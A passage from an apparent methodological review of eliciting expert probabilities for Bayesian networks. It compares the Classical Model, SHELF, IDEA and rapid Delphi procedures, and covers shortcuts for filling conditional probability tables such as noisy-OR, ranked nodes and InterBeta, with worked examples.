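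I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the proportions match, and it grows as they diverge. As *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on the method, explains, the score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would diverge at least this much by chance:

accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom. If the expert is well calibrated and N is large, 2N × I(s, p) has approximately the same distribution. There are 3 degrees of freedom because the four proportions must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.

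Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Expert A: number of true values | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B: number of true values | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For A, the two outer bands each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner bands each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The sum is 0.044, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. A chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so A scores 0.83. For B, the sum is 0.538 − 0.122 − 0.162 + 0.277 = 0.531. Multiplying by 20 gives 10.6, and the score is 0.014. B's 90% ranges missed the true value five times out of ten, and a well-calibrated expert would rarely miss that often.

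A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question. Hanea and Nane also show that small differences between scores mean little. They imagine two experts who give identical ranges and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. This moves two true values from the third band to the second and lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. They therefore advise treating any score above 0.05 as good. However, the weights use the score itself, so the expert with the better medians would get roughly half the weight of the other.

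Some overconfident experts also pass when there are only ten calibration questions. With counts of (2, 3, 3, 2), the true value fell outside an expert's 90% range on four of the ten questions, yet the calibration score is about 0.10. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions in a workshop of a day or more, and note that the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten.

The **information score** rewards experts for being specific. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges for everything. With ten true values split evenly between the two middle bands, such an expert would get an accuracy score of 0.55. The analyst takes a range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers, usually with 10% added at each end, and compares each expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over that range. The formula is the same as before, with the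 expert's probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) in place of s and the share of the range that each band occupies in place of p. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the expert's range. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.1, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

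An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their average information score over the calibration questions. If A has an information score of 0.55 and B has 1.1, A gets 97% of the weight, even though B is twice as informative. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does because the accuracy scores of the best and worst experts in a study typically differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores vary far less. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the calibration questions.

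### Pooling distributions or averaging percentiles

An analyst can combine experts' answers by formula in two ways, and the resulting ranges differ greatly when the experts disagree. Suppose one expert is 90% confident that a quantity is between 10 and 20, another is 90% confident that it is between 40 and 50, and both distributions are bell curves. Averaging their percentiles gives a 90% range of 25 to 35, which neither expert believes. Pooling instead takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the experts give to each value. With equal weights, each expert's range keeps half of its original probability, and the pooled 90% range runs from about 11 to 49. Under the pooled distribution, the chance that the quantity is between 25 and 35 is about one in 2,000.

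Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that averaging experts' percentiles gives a distribution whose variance is never more than the average of the experts' variances, however far apart their estimates are. The variance of an equal-weight pool is that average plus the variance of the experts' means, so disagreement widens the pooled distribution.

Cooke then applied both methods to 49 past studies with calibration questions. The averaged percentiles scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy in 28 of them, compared with 2 for equal-weight pools and 3 for performance-weighted pools. Cooke has an interest in defending the Classical Model, but its weights do not affect the comparison between averaged percentiles and equal-weight pools.

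Averaging percentiles remains popular because it is simple. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' predictions of the epidemic, adopted it, and it is the usual last step in IDEA. Hemming and colleagues defend it because experts understand it and the analyst need not assume a shape for each expert's distribution. They acknowledge that large studies have found it performs poorly and call for more research. Cooke accepts it for interpolation, for example when experts have judged how widely a pollutant spreads after 10 and 20 kilometres and the analyst needs a distribution for 15.

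For a Bayesian network, the choice may not affect the main result. If the modeller enters only the mean of the combined distribution in the table, both methods give the same number, 30 in this example. The choice matters when the modeller varies the entry to see whether the conclusions change, because trying only values from 25 to 35 would miss the possibility that one of the experts is right.

### Consensus or a formula?

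O'Hagan argues for discussion because experts have different evidence and a formula cannot judge their reasons. If two experts use the same argument, an alert facilitator counts it once, whereas an equal-weight pool counts it twice. This matters for a new disease because the specialists may rely on the same few early reports, as many did in the Australian workshops. O'Hagan also asks whose beliefs a pooled distribution represents, since no one person holds them. In SHELF, the final distribution at least represents what the experts think an impartial observer should believe.

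People who prefer to combine answers with a formula worry that in a group discussion, forceful people can dominate, quiet ones can go unheard, and the wish to agree can make the group overconfident. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus may produce artificially narrow distributions. As a safeguard, O'Hagan has a facilitator compare the group's answer with the spread of the individual ones and challenge it if it looks too certain. This depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. O'Hagan writes that the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation, but SHELF's developers write on its website that an untrained person who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent session.

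Cooke favours a formula mainly because analysts can test it. Experts and organisers agree on the rule beforehand, and analysts then use the calibration questions to measure how well each expert and the combination did. Cooke and others have also compared performance weights with equal weights on questions with known answers, and performance weights usually did better. O'Hagan replies that these comparisons use calibration questions, not the questions the experts were brought in to answer.

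Experts may also resent being given a weight of zero. Hanea and Nane reply that a zero weight usually means other experts have already supplied the same knowledge, and that every expert's answers still help set the range of possible values. Their reply is less persuasive when the weights depend on a few questions that could easily have been different.

The weight an expert receives can depend heavily on a few calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports a small study in which three specialists were asked about a new test for motor neurone disease. They answered ten calibration questions separately and then again as a group using SHELF. The Classical Model gave one specialist no weight. That specialist's answers had been very different from the others' on four questions, which asked for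 numbers of people per 100,000 instead of percentages. Without those four questions, the same specialist would have received the largest weight, 0.45. Williams and colleagues also cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

All three ways of combining the specialists' answers did better than any single specialist on two of the three measures. The Classical Model's medians were closest to the truth, while SHELF scored best on the two measures that considered the whole distribution. But the group session was held second, and the specialists saw everyone's first answers, so part of the improvement may have come from answering again. With three experts and ten questions, the study is too small to show which protocol is better.

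Its results do illustrate what each side dislikes. The SHELF distributions were narrower than the pooled ones, which might mean the specialists had learned from each other or become overconfident. The equal-weight pool for one probability had peaks near 0.8 and 1.0 and a dip at 0.9, which is a fair record of a disagreement but not something any single person would believe.

O'Hagan thinks that nobody can yet say which protocol is best. Testing this properly would mean assigning many real experts to protocols at random and asking them about quantities in their own field whose true values later became known, which researchers have considered impractical. Soares and colleagues suggest a consensus method where evidence is scarce, but advise against one where decision-makers need to see how far experts disagree. Both conditions apply to a new disease, so IDEA is a reasonable compromise because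 the experts share their evidence but keep their own final answers. Pooling those answers would be safer than averaging their percentiles.

### What each protocol costs

| Protocol | Experts | Questions | Meetings | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Four to eight, or many more | Same questionnaire, two or more times | None | Instructions that experts can follow alone |
| SHELF | Four to eight | Three quantities in O'Hagan's one-day workshop | Face to face if possible, or by video | Evidence dossier, training, skilled facilitator |
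| Classical Model | At least four, preferably six | Questions of interest plus 10 to 15 calibration questions | Individual interviews, or a workshop of half a day to three days | Finding calibration questions, and a trial run with one or two specialists |
| IDEA | 10 to 20 | 15 to 20 a day in person, up to 30 over several weeks | Opening meeting and discussion, in person or remote | Two weeks to four months, then two to six weeks to run |

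Experts who help write or check the calibration questions for the Classical Model cannot then take part, which is a loss in a small field. Remote questionnaires save travel but lead to more errors. The review of clinical-trial elicitations reports that experts often answer on the wrong scale when no statistician is present to help.

Soares and colleagues suggest a fifth protocol, from Britain's Medical Research Council, for urgent decisions. Experts answer individually, and the analyst pools their answers with equal weights, so nobody has to convene a group or find calibration questions. This advice, like the task force's other recommendations, comes from its experience and not from a trial comparing the protocols. Soares and colleagues also warn that elicitation may not be worth the effort if experts know too little to narrow the range, giving the infection rate of a new virus as an example.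 They would still go ahead if a better understanding of the uncertainty could change the decision.

None of these protocols suits a large network. O'Hagan's workshop produced three distributions in a day, and half the day went on preparation. At twice that pace, a network with 300 probabilities would take 50 days of meetings. IDEA, at 15 to 20 questions a day, would take each expert 15 to 20 days for the same network.

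## Which faster procedures exist, and what do they give up?

A modeller who has two weeks, or one afternoon with a specialist, cannot run a full protocol for every probability in a network. Faster procedures either make each question easier to answer or leave out some of the steps that catch mistakes. Their designers mostly tested whether experts could finish in time and collected much less evidence on how good the answers were.

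### Ranking instead of numbers

Experts can most easily judge which of two events is more likely. Jaspersen and Montibeller (2015), in *Probability elicitation under severe time pressure*, ask experts only to rank events by likelihood, and an algorithm turns the ranking into probabilities. The method is meant for experts who must judge many events repeatedly. They also point out that even an expert who is good with numbers may refuse to give them because there is little hard evidence, the threat is new, or the subject is politically sensitive.

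The algorithm rests on the principle of maximum entropy, under which an analyst assumes nothing beyond what the expert has provided. Applying this to a ranking takes some care. Suppose a patient's breathlessness has exactly one of three causes, and a doctor ranks pneumonia first, a blood clot second and heart failure third. The most even probabilities that fit this order are one-third each, which throws the ranking away. A common rule in multicriteria decision analysis, the field from which Jaspersen and Montibeller took the ranking approach, avoids this by treating every set of probabilities that fits the order as equally plausible and taking the average. For three events, these sets form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the average is the mean of the corners:

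- pneumonia: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%
- blood clot: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 28%
- heart failure: (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 11%

Other rules would give somewhat different figures, but any rule that uses only the order produces the same probabilities whether a doctor is nearly certain of pneumonia or thinks it only slightly more likely than a clot.

Rare events make this worse. If three exotic animal diseases could each independently reach a country this year, their probabilities need not add up to 100%, and the same averaging rule gives 75%, 50% and 25%. Those figures would be far too high for diseases that arrive once in a generation. Jaspersen and Montibeller's method has separate procedures for independent events and for low-probability events.

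Researchers used simulation to test the accuracy of probabilities derived from experts' rankings, then used the method to help the British government's environment department rank threats to animal health. A simulation can measure how much information is lost when an expert's probabilities are reduced to a ranking, but not whether experts rank real threats correctly. Ranking works better for setting priorities than for building a Bayesian network, where the conclusions often depend on whether a probability is 95% or 99.5%.

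### A scale with words and numbers

Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues needed about 900 probabilities for the part of an oesophageal cancer network that works out how far the disease has spread. They spent over a year, on and off, trying standard methods on two cancer specialists without success (*Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, 2002). When the specialists marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 50 and 100, they had little to go by and tended to space their marks attractively. Asking for a count out of 100 patients failed because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands, and the specialists could not picture 100 patients with the same kind of tumour. The team also tried gambles, in which the expert chooses between a lottery with known odds and one that pays out if, say, a patient has a large tumour. These took too long, and some of the situations seemed unethical.

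The team then wrote each table entry as a question about one patient, such as how likely it is that a small tumour of a given shape has grown into the muscle layer but no further. Next to the question was a vertical line with these markings:

| Word | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

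The words are translations from Dutch. The team chose them by asking people which expressions they normally used, and set the spacing by having other people compare the expressions in pairs. The specialists laid out all the questions for one row of a table together, answered the easiest first, and divided the remaining probability among the others. They discussed each answer and marked the line together.

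The experts gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. The full set took five interviews of about two hours, or 90 probabilities an hour, so the higher rate presumably leaves out explanations and breaks. At 90 an hour, a network with 300 probabilities would need less than three and a half hours of an expert's time, compared with 25 hours at five minutes each. The modellers did not save as much time. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, the team's first paper on the method, reports that they spent about ten hours preparing each interview and two to five hours processing the answers, and that the interviews were spread over two months.

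The specialists also supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities indirectly, through what the team called trends. For example, they judged that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" than those with another type. The modellers took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would be one level deeper. Hypothetical probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% for four depths would therefore become 18%, 38%, 31% and 13% for patients with ulcerating tumours.

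It is unclear how much of the speed came from the scale. The specialists already had a year's practice at putting their knowledge into numbers, and they knew that the modellers would later refine the most influential answers. Witteman and Renooij later tested scales labelled with words, numbers or both on general practitioners, and found no difference in the probabilities the doctors gave. The least experienced doctors preferred words and the most experienced preferred numbers, so the main advantage of the combined scale may be that it suits everyone.

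Van der Gaag and colleagues could check 368 of the probabilities against the records of 156 patients. In 68% of cases, the specialists' figure lay within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the records. If all their figures had been right, the share should have been nearer 95%, although the formula for the interval is unreliable for small groups of patients. It gives an interval of zero width when none of the patients had the feature, so even a sensible answer of 2% would count as a miss. The test was lenient in other respects, because the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average and the patients came from the specialists' own hospital.

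In a first trial, the network's most likely cancer stage matched the recorded one for 51% of the patients. This rose to 85% after the team corrected errors in the records and added three variables for diagnostic tests it had left out. The team found these faults by studying the same patients, so the network would probably do less well on new ones. Still, rough probabilities gave a fairly accurate result once the diagram was more complete.

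The scale is weakest at its ends. It has no mark between 85 and 100, and on a ten-centimetre line, 95% and 99.5% are less than half a centimetre apart. In the invented swab test, a difference of that size in specificity greatly changed the conclusion. The specialists almost never chose values close to 0 or 100, but they often chose 0 or 100 itself. Excluding one variable whose value follows by definition from its parents, 268 of the remaining 756 probabilities were exactly 0% or 100%. Some of these must follow from logic or anatomy. But where a specialist used zero to mean "very unlikely", no later evidence can raise that probability.

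Van der Gaag and colleagues therefore treat the scale as a first pass. The modellers enter the rough numbers, run a sensitivity analysis to find which ones affect the conclusions most, and use the experts' remaining time to reassess those numbers with a slower method. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but the analysis starts from rough numbers and may miss an entry that matters only when another one changes.

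### Group procedures for a few weeks

Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, built a whole network about tuberculosis among migrants to Australia by surveying eight health specialists entirely by email and through a website. The network had only eight variables, including age, region of origin, blood test result and future disease.

The specialists practised on a puzzle about why a lawn is wet, then answered questions about which variables directly influence which. Eight variables allow 56 possible arrows, but the modellers sorted the variables by time. This ruled out arrows such as one from future disease to a person's age, and left 34. Each "yes" counted as +1 and each "no" as −1, and the modellers kept arrows with a total score of at least 3. In a second round, the specialists could see one another's answers and comments. Each round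 was due to last three days, but the organisers extended the deadlines.

The vote left out one obvious arrow, from the decision to do a blood test to the result of that test, because several specialists had not noticed that "no result" was a possible state, so the modellers added it themselves. For the probabilities, they asked about only 18 of the 138 table rows, again in two rounds, and filled in the other 120 with software that interpolates between best and worst cases. Most of the probabilities therefore came from the modellers' assumptions about how the causes combine.

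One of the researchers was already building a larger model of the same problem by ordinary face-to-face methods, which allowed an unusual comparison:

| Probability | Online Delphi | Model built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Latent tuberculosis now | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Active tuberculosis now | 0.27% | 0.004% |
| Latent tuberculosis in three to five years | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| Active tuberculosis in three to five years | 1.02% | 0.98% |

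Nicholson and colleagues call the agreement exceptionally good in most cases, which is fair for the first and last rows. But the probability that a migrant has active tuberculosis on arrival is nearly 70 times higher in the Delphi model, and a screening programme depends on that number. Neither model is known to be right. The two models also had different variables and purposes, and one of the specialists had helped to set up the survey, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

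Other rapid procedures produce agreed statements instead of probabilities. *A multi-stage approach to support timely health policy decisions during crisis* (Velarde Crézé, Duperrex and colleagues, 2024) describes a "fast-track Delphi", designed because an ordinary Delphi can take months. The experts meet once, for up to two hours, to propose ideas and vote on which matter most. The organisers turn these into statements, which the experts rate from 1 to 9 in two online rounds, seeing the group's ratings before the second. A statement passes if the median rating is at least 7 and the middle half of the ratings spans no more than 3 points.

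In a trial on regulating disposable e-cigarettes, 23 experts finished in 18 days and agreed on 21 of 26 statements. However, the organisers had sent invitations 31 days before the meeting, so the exercise took about seven weeks in total. The organisers recommend recruiting a panel before a crisis begins. The rule for agreement is also fairly loose, since a statement can pass even if a quarter of the panel rates it 4 or lower. Velarde Crézé and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the procedure's feasibility but did not validate it. A modeller could use it to decide which variables and arrows belong in a diagram, but would still have to ask for the numbers separately.

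A British group cut formalities further. *Template for Rapid Iterative Consensus of Experts (TRICE)* (Chater, Shorter and colleagues, 2021) describes how psychologists wrote public health guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. One member drafted each document, and the others commented on a shared copy and in weekly hour-long online meetings. Officials and outside readers then reviewed it. The group produced 18 documents, each in 4 to 156 days, with a median of seven drafts and 18 experts per document. The publisher's workload caused many of the longer delays.

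Answers in TRICE are not anonymous. Everybody also agreed beforehand to use the same theory of behaviour change, which Chater and colleagues say sped up the work and gave the group a single voice. This would be a serious drawback for a causal model, because experts who start from the same theory will probably draw the same arrows, whether or not the arrows are right.

### Judging against the clock

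*Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) reports two experiments in which time pressure hurt performance in only one of four comparisons between people with and without it. Psychologists have often assumed that time pressure makes judgements worse because people fall back on shortcuts. The experiments tested how people use base rates, meaning how common each outcome is before one looks at the particular case. Participants saw one of two cues, predicted which outcome would follow, and learned from experience how often each outcome occurred. In one comparison, time pressure improved performance by leading people to pick the likelier outcome more often. In two others, it changed their choices without making them better or worse overall.

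Participants' choices suggested that they were picking the outcome that matched the cue, regardless of the probabilities. This shortcut would help when the matching outcome was also the more likely one and hurt otherwise. So hurrying does not always reduce accuracy, but the experiments provide only weak evidence about elicitation, because participants predicted outcomes and did not state probabilities. A specialist with 900 table entries to fill is also under a different kind of pressure from someone with a time limit on each choice.

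Renooij judges that faster elicitation methods are more prone to bias, since people marking a scale tend towards its middle or space their answers evenly. A direct test would have the same experts judge the same quantities quickly and then slowly, and compare both sets of answers with the true values. The tuberculosis comparison is the closest substitute here, but it differs from such a test in too many ways to show how much accuracy is lost. The loss is therefore inferred from the steps each procedure leaves out.

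### What the missing steps would have caught

| Procedure | Scored calibration questions | Training | Discussion | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-and-number scale | None | Explanation in the first interview, after a year of failed attempts | The two experts answer together | Only for influential entries |
| Tuberculosis Delphi | None | Practice for the arrows, a written guide for the probabilities | Written comments | Yes |
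| Fast-track Delphi | None | Background papers | One meeting, then written comments | Yes |
| TRICE | None | None, but a shared theory | Weekly meetings | Repeated drafts |

Ranking is a way of asking questions, so a facilitator could combine it with any of these steps. Ranking loses the size of the differences between events, which neither discussion nor a second ranking can restore.

Without calibration questions, nobody knows which experts are overconfident, or whether all of them are, and more discussion does not fix this. The Dutch team partly made up for leaving out these questions by later comparing the experts' answers with patient records, but a team modelling a new disease has no past records.

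The tuberculosis survey shows what poor training can do. The specialists had practised drawing arrows, but had only a written guide to the website where they entered probabilities. On a handful of occasions, two of them gave answers that were the exact opposite of what the modellers expected. The modellers assumed these were slips and reversed them. They were probably right, but they could do this only because the answers were so odd. If a specialist had misread a question and been wrong by 15 points, nobody would have noticed.

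When experts answer together from the start, as with the Dutch scale and TRICE, one may defer to another without anyone realising. The modeller also loses the spread between their private answers, which helps in deciding how far to vary an entry in a sensitivity analysis. The fast-track Delphi keeps ratings anonymous, but a well-known speaker in the opening meeting can still influence which ideas reach the questionnaire.

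Skipping the second round can leave misunderstandings in place. When the tuberculosis specialists judged the outlook for a young child with an untreated latent infection, their first answers varied widely, even though they generally reported medium to high confidence. After they read one another's comments, the differences disappeared. The comments may have cleared up a confusion, or the specialists may only have moved towards the group.

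Repeating every question is impractical in a large network, but Renooij describes a quicker check. The modeller shows the expert several rows of the same table side by side and asks whether the differences between them look right. She cites a study in which an expert who considered these relationships while answering gave much the same probabilities when asked again. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, but the check takes minutes and can expose a reversed answer before it enters the model.

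## How can a large probability table be filled from a few judgements?

Each new parent multiplies the size of a conditional probability table. If a child and its three parents have three states each, the table has 27 rows and 81 entries. A fourth such parent raises this to 243 entries. Each row adds up to 100%, so the expert can skip one entry per row, but this still leaves 54 judgements for the smaller table and 162 for the larger. At five minutes each, the fourth parent adds nine hours of work on a single variable. The questions also become harder, because some may involve combinations that no doctor has seen.

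The simplest way to reduce the number of judgements is to give the variables fewer states. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a network about pollinators in Britain, which ten experts filled in using the IDEA protocol. The network's largest table gives the abundance of honey bees for each combination of disease, weather and environment. The modellers had planned more than two states for these parents but cut them to two so that the experts could finish in time. With three states each, the table would have had 27 rows instead of 8. However, if the weather can only be good or bad, an average summer has to count as one or the other.

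### Changing the diagram

Modellers can also shrink a table by changing the diagram. They can remove the parent with the least influence, which experts usually find easy to identify. Or they can put a new variable between some of the parents and the child, a step called divorcing. Suppose two of the four parents in the 243-entry table act through a new three-state variable. The new variable's table needs 18 judgements and the child's now needs 54, for a total of 72 instead of 162. If a simple rule fixes the new variable, such as "present only if both parents are present", its table needs no probabilities from experts.

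Divorcing works best for parents that affect each other's influence on the child. The child no longer depends directly on the two divorced parents, so the model cannot represent a special effect of combining one of them with one of the other two parents.

### The noisy-OR rule

The best-known shortcut for filling the table is the noisy-OR rule, which Pearl introduced in the 1980s for causes and effects that are either present or absent. The expert gives each cause a strength, the probability that it would produce the effect alone. The causes are assumed to work independently, so the strength of one does not depend on whether another is present. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and the probability of that is the product of their separate probabilities of failure.

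The diagram never includes every cause, so modellers usually add a "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. Suppose severe illness has three listed causes, A, B and C, with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and a leak of 0.05. The probabilities that each fails to produce the illness are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 for the causes and 0.95 for the leak.

| Causes present | Calculation | Probability of severe illness |
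|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.95 | 5% |
| A | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 | 62% |
| B | 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 | 34% |
| C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 | 24% |
| A and B | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 73% |
| A and C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 70% |
| B and C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 47% |
| A, B and C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 79% |

Four judgements fill all eight rows. With ten causes, the expert would give 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

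A doctor cannot easily imagine a patient with cause A and no other cause, known or unknown, so it is more natural to ask how many of 100 patients with A, but without B or C, become severely ill. The answer, 62, includes the leak, which the modeller then has to remove by calculating 1 − 0.38/0.95 = 0.6.

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) argues that the rule suits medicine because a disease is usually, by definition, enough to cause its symptoms on its own. It acknowledges that causes will probably interact, but treats the multiplication as a good approximation. Every causal influence in the medical network described in *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) follows the leaky version of the rule.

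The rule does not fit every table. *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (Rohmer, 2020) cites a study of three existing networks, in which an extension of the rule to variables with several states fitted up to half the tables in two of them. The rule can therefore save only a modest share of the probabilities in a whole network. Blomaard and colleagues cite a network for detecting swine fever early, in which the leaky rule cut the number of probabilities from 470 to 348.

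### When causes interact

Suppose an infection seldom makes healthy people severely ill (strength 0.1), a weakened immune system seldom does so without the infection (strength 0.05), and the leak is 0.01. If 70% of people with both become severely ill, the noisy-OR rule gives far too low a probability, 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 15%. Raising the strengths enough to correct this would make the probabilities for each cause alone wrong, because the rule's combined probability never exceeds the sum of the strengths and the leak, here 16%. The rule also cannot represent a treatment that protects people, because adding a cause never lowers the probability.

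Noisy-OR also gives wrong results when we reason backwards from the effect. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is not severely ill, then learns that the patient is infected. A weakened immune system should now seem much less likely, because the two together would probably have caused severe illness. Under noisy-OR, learning of the infection does not change the probability of a weakened immune system, because the causes are independent once the effect is known to be absent. Rohmer describes a correction that needs one more number from the expert.

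Drury and colleagues consider the independence assumption too strong for most real systems. In their alternative, interacting parents share one mechanism, and only the separate mechanisms act independently. The infection and the weakened immune system would share a small table with four rows, and any unrelated cause would keep its own strength. Experts can often describe in words how a group works, for example that either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to keep honey bees from foraging. But the shared mechanism may not correspond to anything real, so an expert may not know what a question about its probability means.

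In a separate paper, Drury and colleagues tried these simplifications on one table from the Spanish heart disease network, which gives the probability of anxiety depending on hypertension, sex, depression and hours of sleep. The full table has 24 rows and needs 24 probabilities. For each approach, they looked for the version that came closest to the known table. Dividing their error scores by the number of rows gives the average error:

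| Simplification | Probabilities needed | Average error per row (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group the parents that interact | 14 | 1.5 |
| Remove one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Give each parent its own mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Divorce two parents | 8 | 2.1 |
| Combine all parents by one yes-or-no rule | 2 | 5.3 |

Divorcing two parents did better than removing one, and needed fewer probabilities. The errors look small, but anxiety was uncommon in most rows, so an error of two percentage points could be a large part of the true figure. They are also the lowest errors each approach could achieve, because a computer chose the structure and the probabilities using the correct answers, which an expert would not have. The test also covers only one table.

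### Calculating the rows between the extremes

Many variables in a disease model have ordered states, such as bad, fair and good. Four methods use this order to calculate most of a table from a few judgements. We can compare them using an invented patient whose recovery can be poor, partial or full and depends equally on the lungs and the heart. An expert judges that if both are bad, the chances of poor, partial and full recovery are 80%, 19% and 1%. If both are good, the chances are 1%, 19% and 80%. The modeller wants to calculate the row for bad lungs and a good heart.

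The ranked nodes method places every variable on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. If a variable has three states, each covers a third of the scale. For each row of the table, software calculates a central value from the parents' positions and draws a bell curve around it, cut off at 0 and 1. The share of the area under the curve that falls in each third is the probability of that state. The expert chooses a weight for each parent, the width of the curve, and how to combine the parents. Experts usually use a weighted average, but they can use a weighted minimum where one bad parent is enough to spoil the result. Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, give the example of software testing, which needs both good testers and enough effort.

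Fenton and colleagues developed ranked nodes after watching experts struggle to fill in full tables. In a project for a telecoms company, engineers filled in 125 entries by hand, going back and forth to keep them consistent. In the finished table, when the testing staff were of medium quality, improving the testing process from very low to low raised the most likely effectiveness from medium to high, but improving it further lowered it to medium again. With ranked nodes, the engineers needed only two weights and a spread.

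In another project, six experts spent 12 hours together on a table with 324 entries and judged only 81 of them. Fenton and colleagues estimate that the same group would need one hour with ranked nodes. Two of the three researchers also worked for Agena, whose commercial software, AgenaRisk, automates the method. They compared the method's results with the experts' own tables, not with observed frequencies, so the evidence that it saves time is stronger than the evidence that it is accurate.

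Das's weighted sum algorithm, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, avoids asking experts about situations they can hardly imagine. His example is a company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, training and management, each with five states. Experts can hardly imagine a company with very high morale, very poor training and very poor managers, so their answers about it mean little. Instead, the expert takes each state of each parent, says which states of the other parents usually go with it, and judges the child's probabilities only for these combinations. This takes at most 15 rows in the example, and only 5 if the states match one to one, compared with 125 for the full table. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the algorithm fills every other row with a weighted average of the judged rows.

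The results can be odd. If morale gets half the weight, a company with very high morale but very poor training and management has a 40% chance of very high efficiency, a 40% chance of very low efficiency and only a 3% chance of average efficiency. Das accepts this as a fair picture of a confusing case. He argues that the calculation imitates how an expert would reason from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, but he does not test it against data.

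With functional interpolation, the expert judges only the rows in which every parent is in its best or worst state. The modeller fits a curve to each of these rows and interpolates between the curves to fill the remaining rows. Because the expert judges these extreme rows directly, the table can show interactions between parents that a set of weights would miss. The number of rows to judge doubles with each added parent, from 8 for three parents to 16 for four.

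InterBeta needs only the best row and the worst row. The modeller fits a beta distribution to each, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Every other row gets a weight W between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), calculated from the parents' states and, if the expert supplies them, from weights for the parents. The parameters for that row are then

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst), and likewise for β.

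In the recovery example, a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 4 fits the worst row, and one with α = 4 and β = 1 fits the best row. Bad lungs and a good heart give W = 0.5, so α and β are both 2.5, and the curve peaks in the middle.

| Method | Poor recovery | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | about 41% | 19% | about 41% |
| InterBeta | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| Ranked nodes, weighted average | 17% | 66% | 17% |
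| Functional interpolation | the expert judges this row | | |

For ranked nodes, the width of the curve is chosen so that a patient with good lungs and a good heart has an 80% chance of full recovery.

The same beliefs about the two extreme cases could therefore give a 19% or a 66% chance of partial recovery, depending on the method. The difference resembles the one between pooling experts' distributions and averaging their percentiles. The two-peaked distribution is right if such patients tend either to recover or to decline. But if bad lungs alone are enough to prevent recovery, all three calculated rows are wrong, and the modeller would need to use a weighted minimum or ask the expert directly about this combination.

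### How well the methods reproduce an expert's table

Blomaard and colleagues tested InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables that experts had already filled in completely. The tables came from the pollinator network, a network on household food security in the Australian state of Victoria, and one on polar bear survival. Sixteen were from the polar bear network, and the other 18 were versions of just two tables, either from individual experts or combined across experts, so the test covers fewer kinds of relationship than 34 separate tables would.

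They treated each expert table as the truth and measured how far the calculated one diverged from it, using the same relative information that Cooke uses to score experts, averaged over the rows. Zero means that the tables match. They also counted how often the two tables agreed on the child's most likely state. The largest table, on sea ice in the polar bear network, has 288 entries:

| Method | Numbers from the expert | Divergence | Rows with the same most likely state |
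|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
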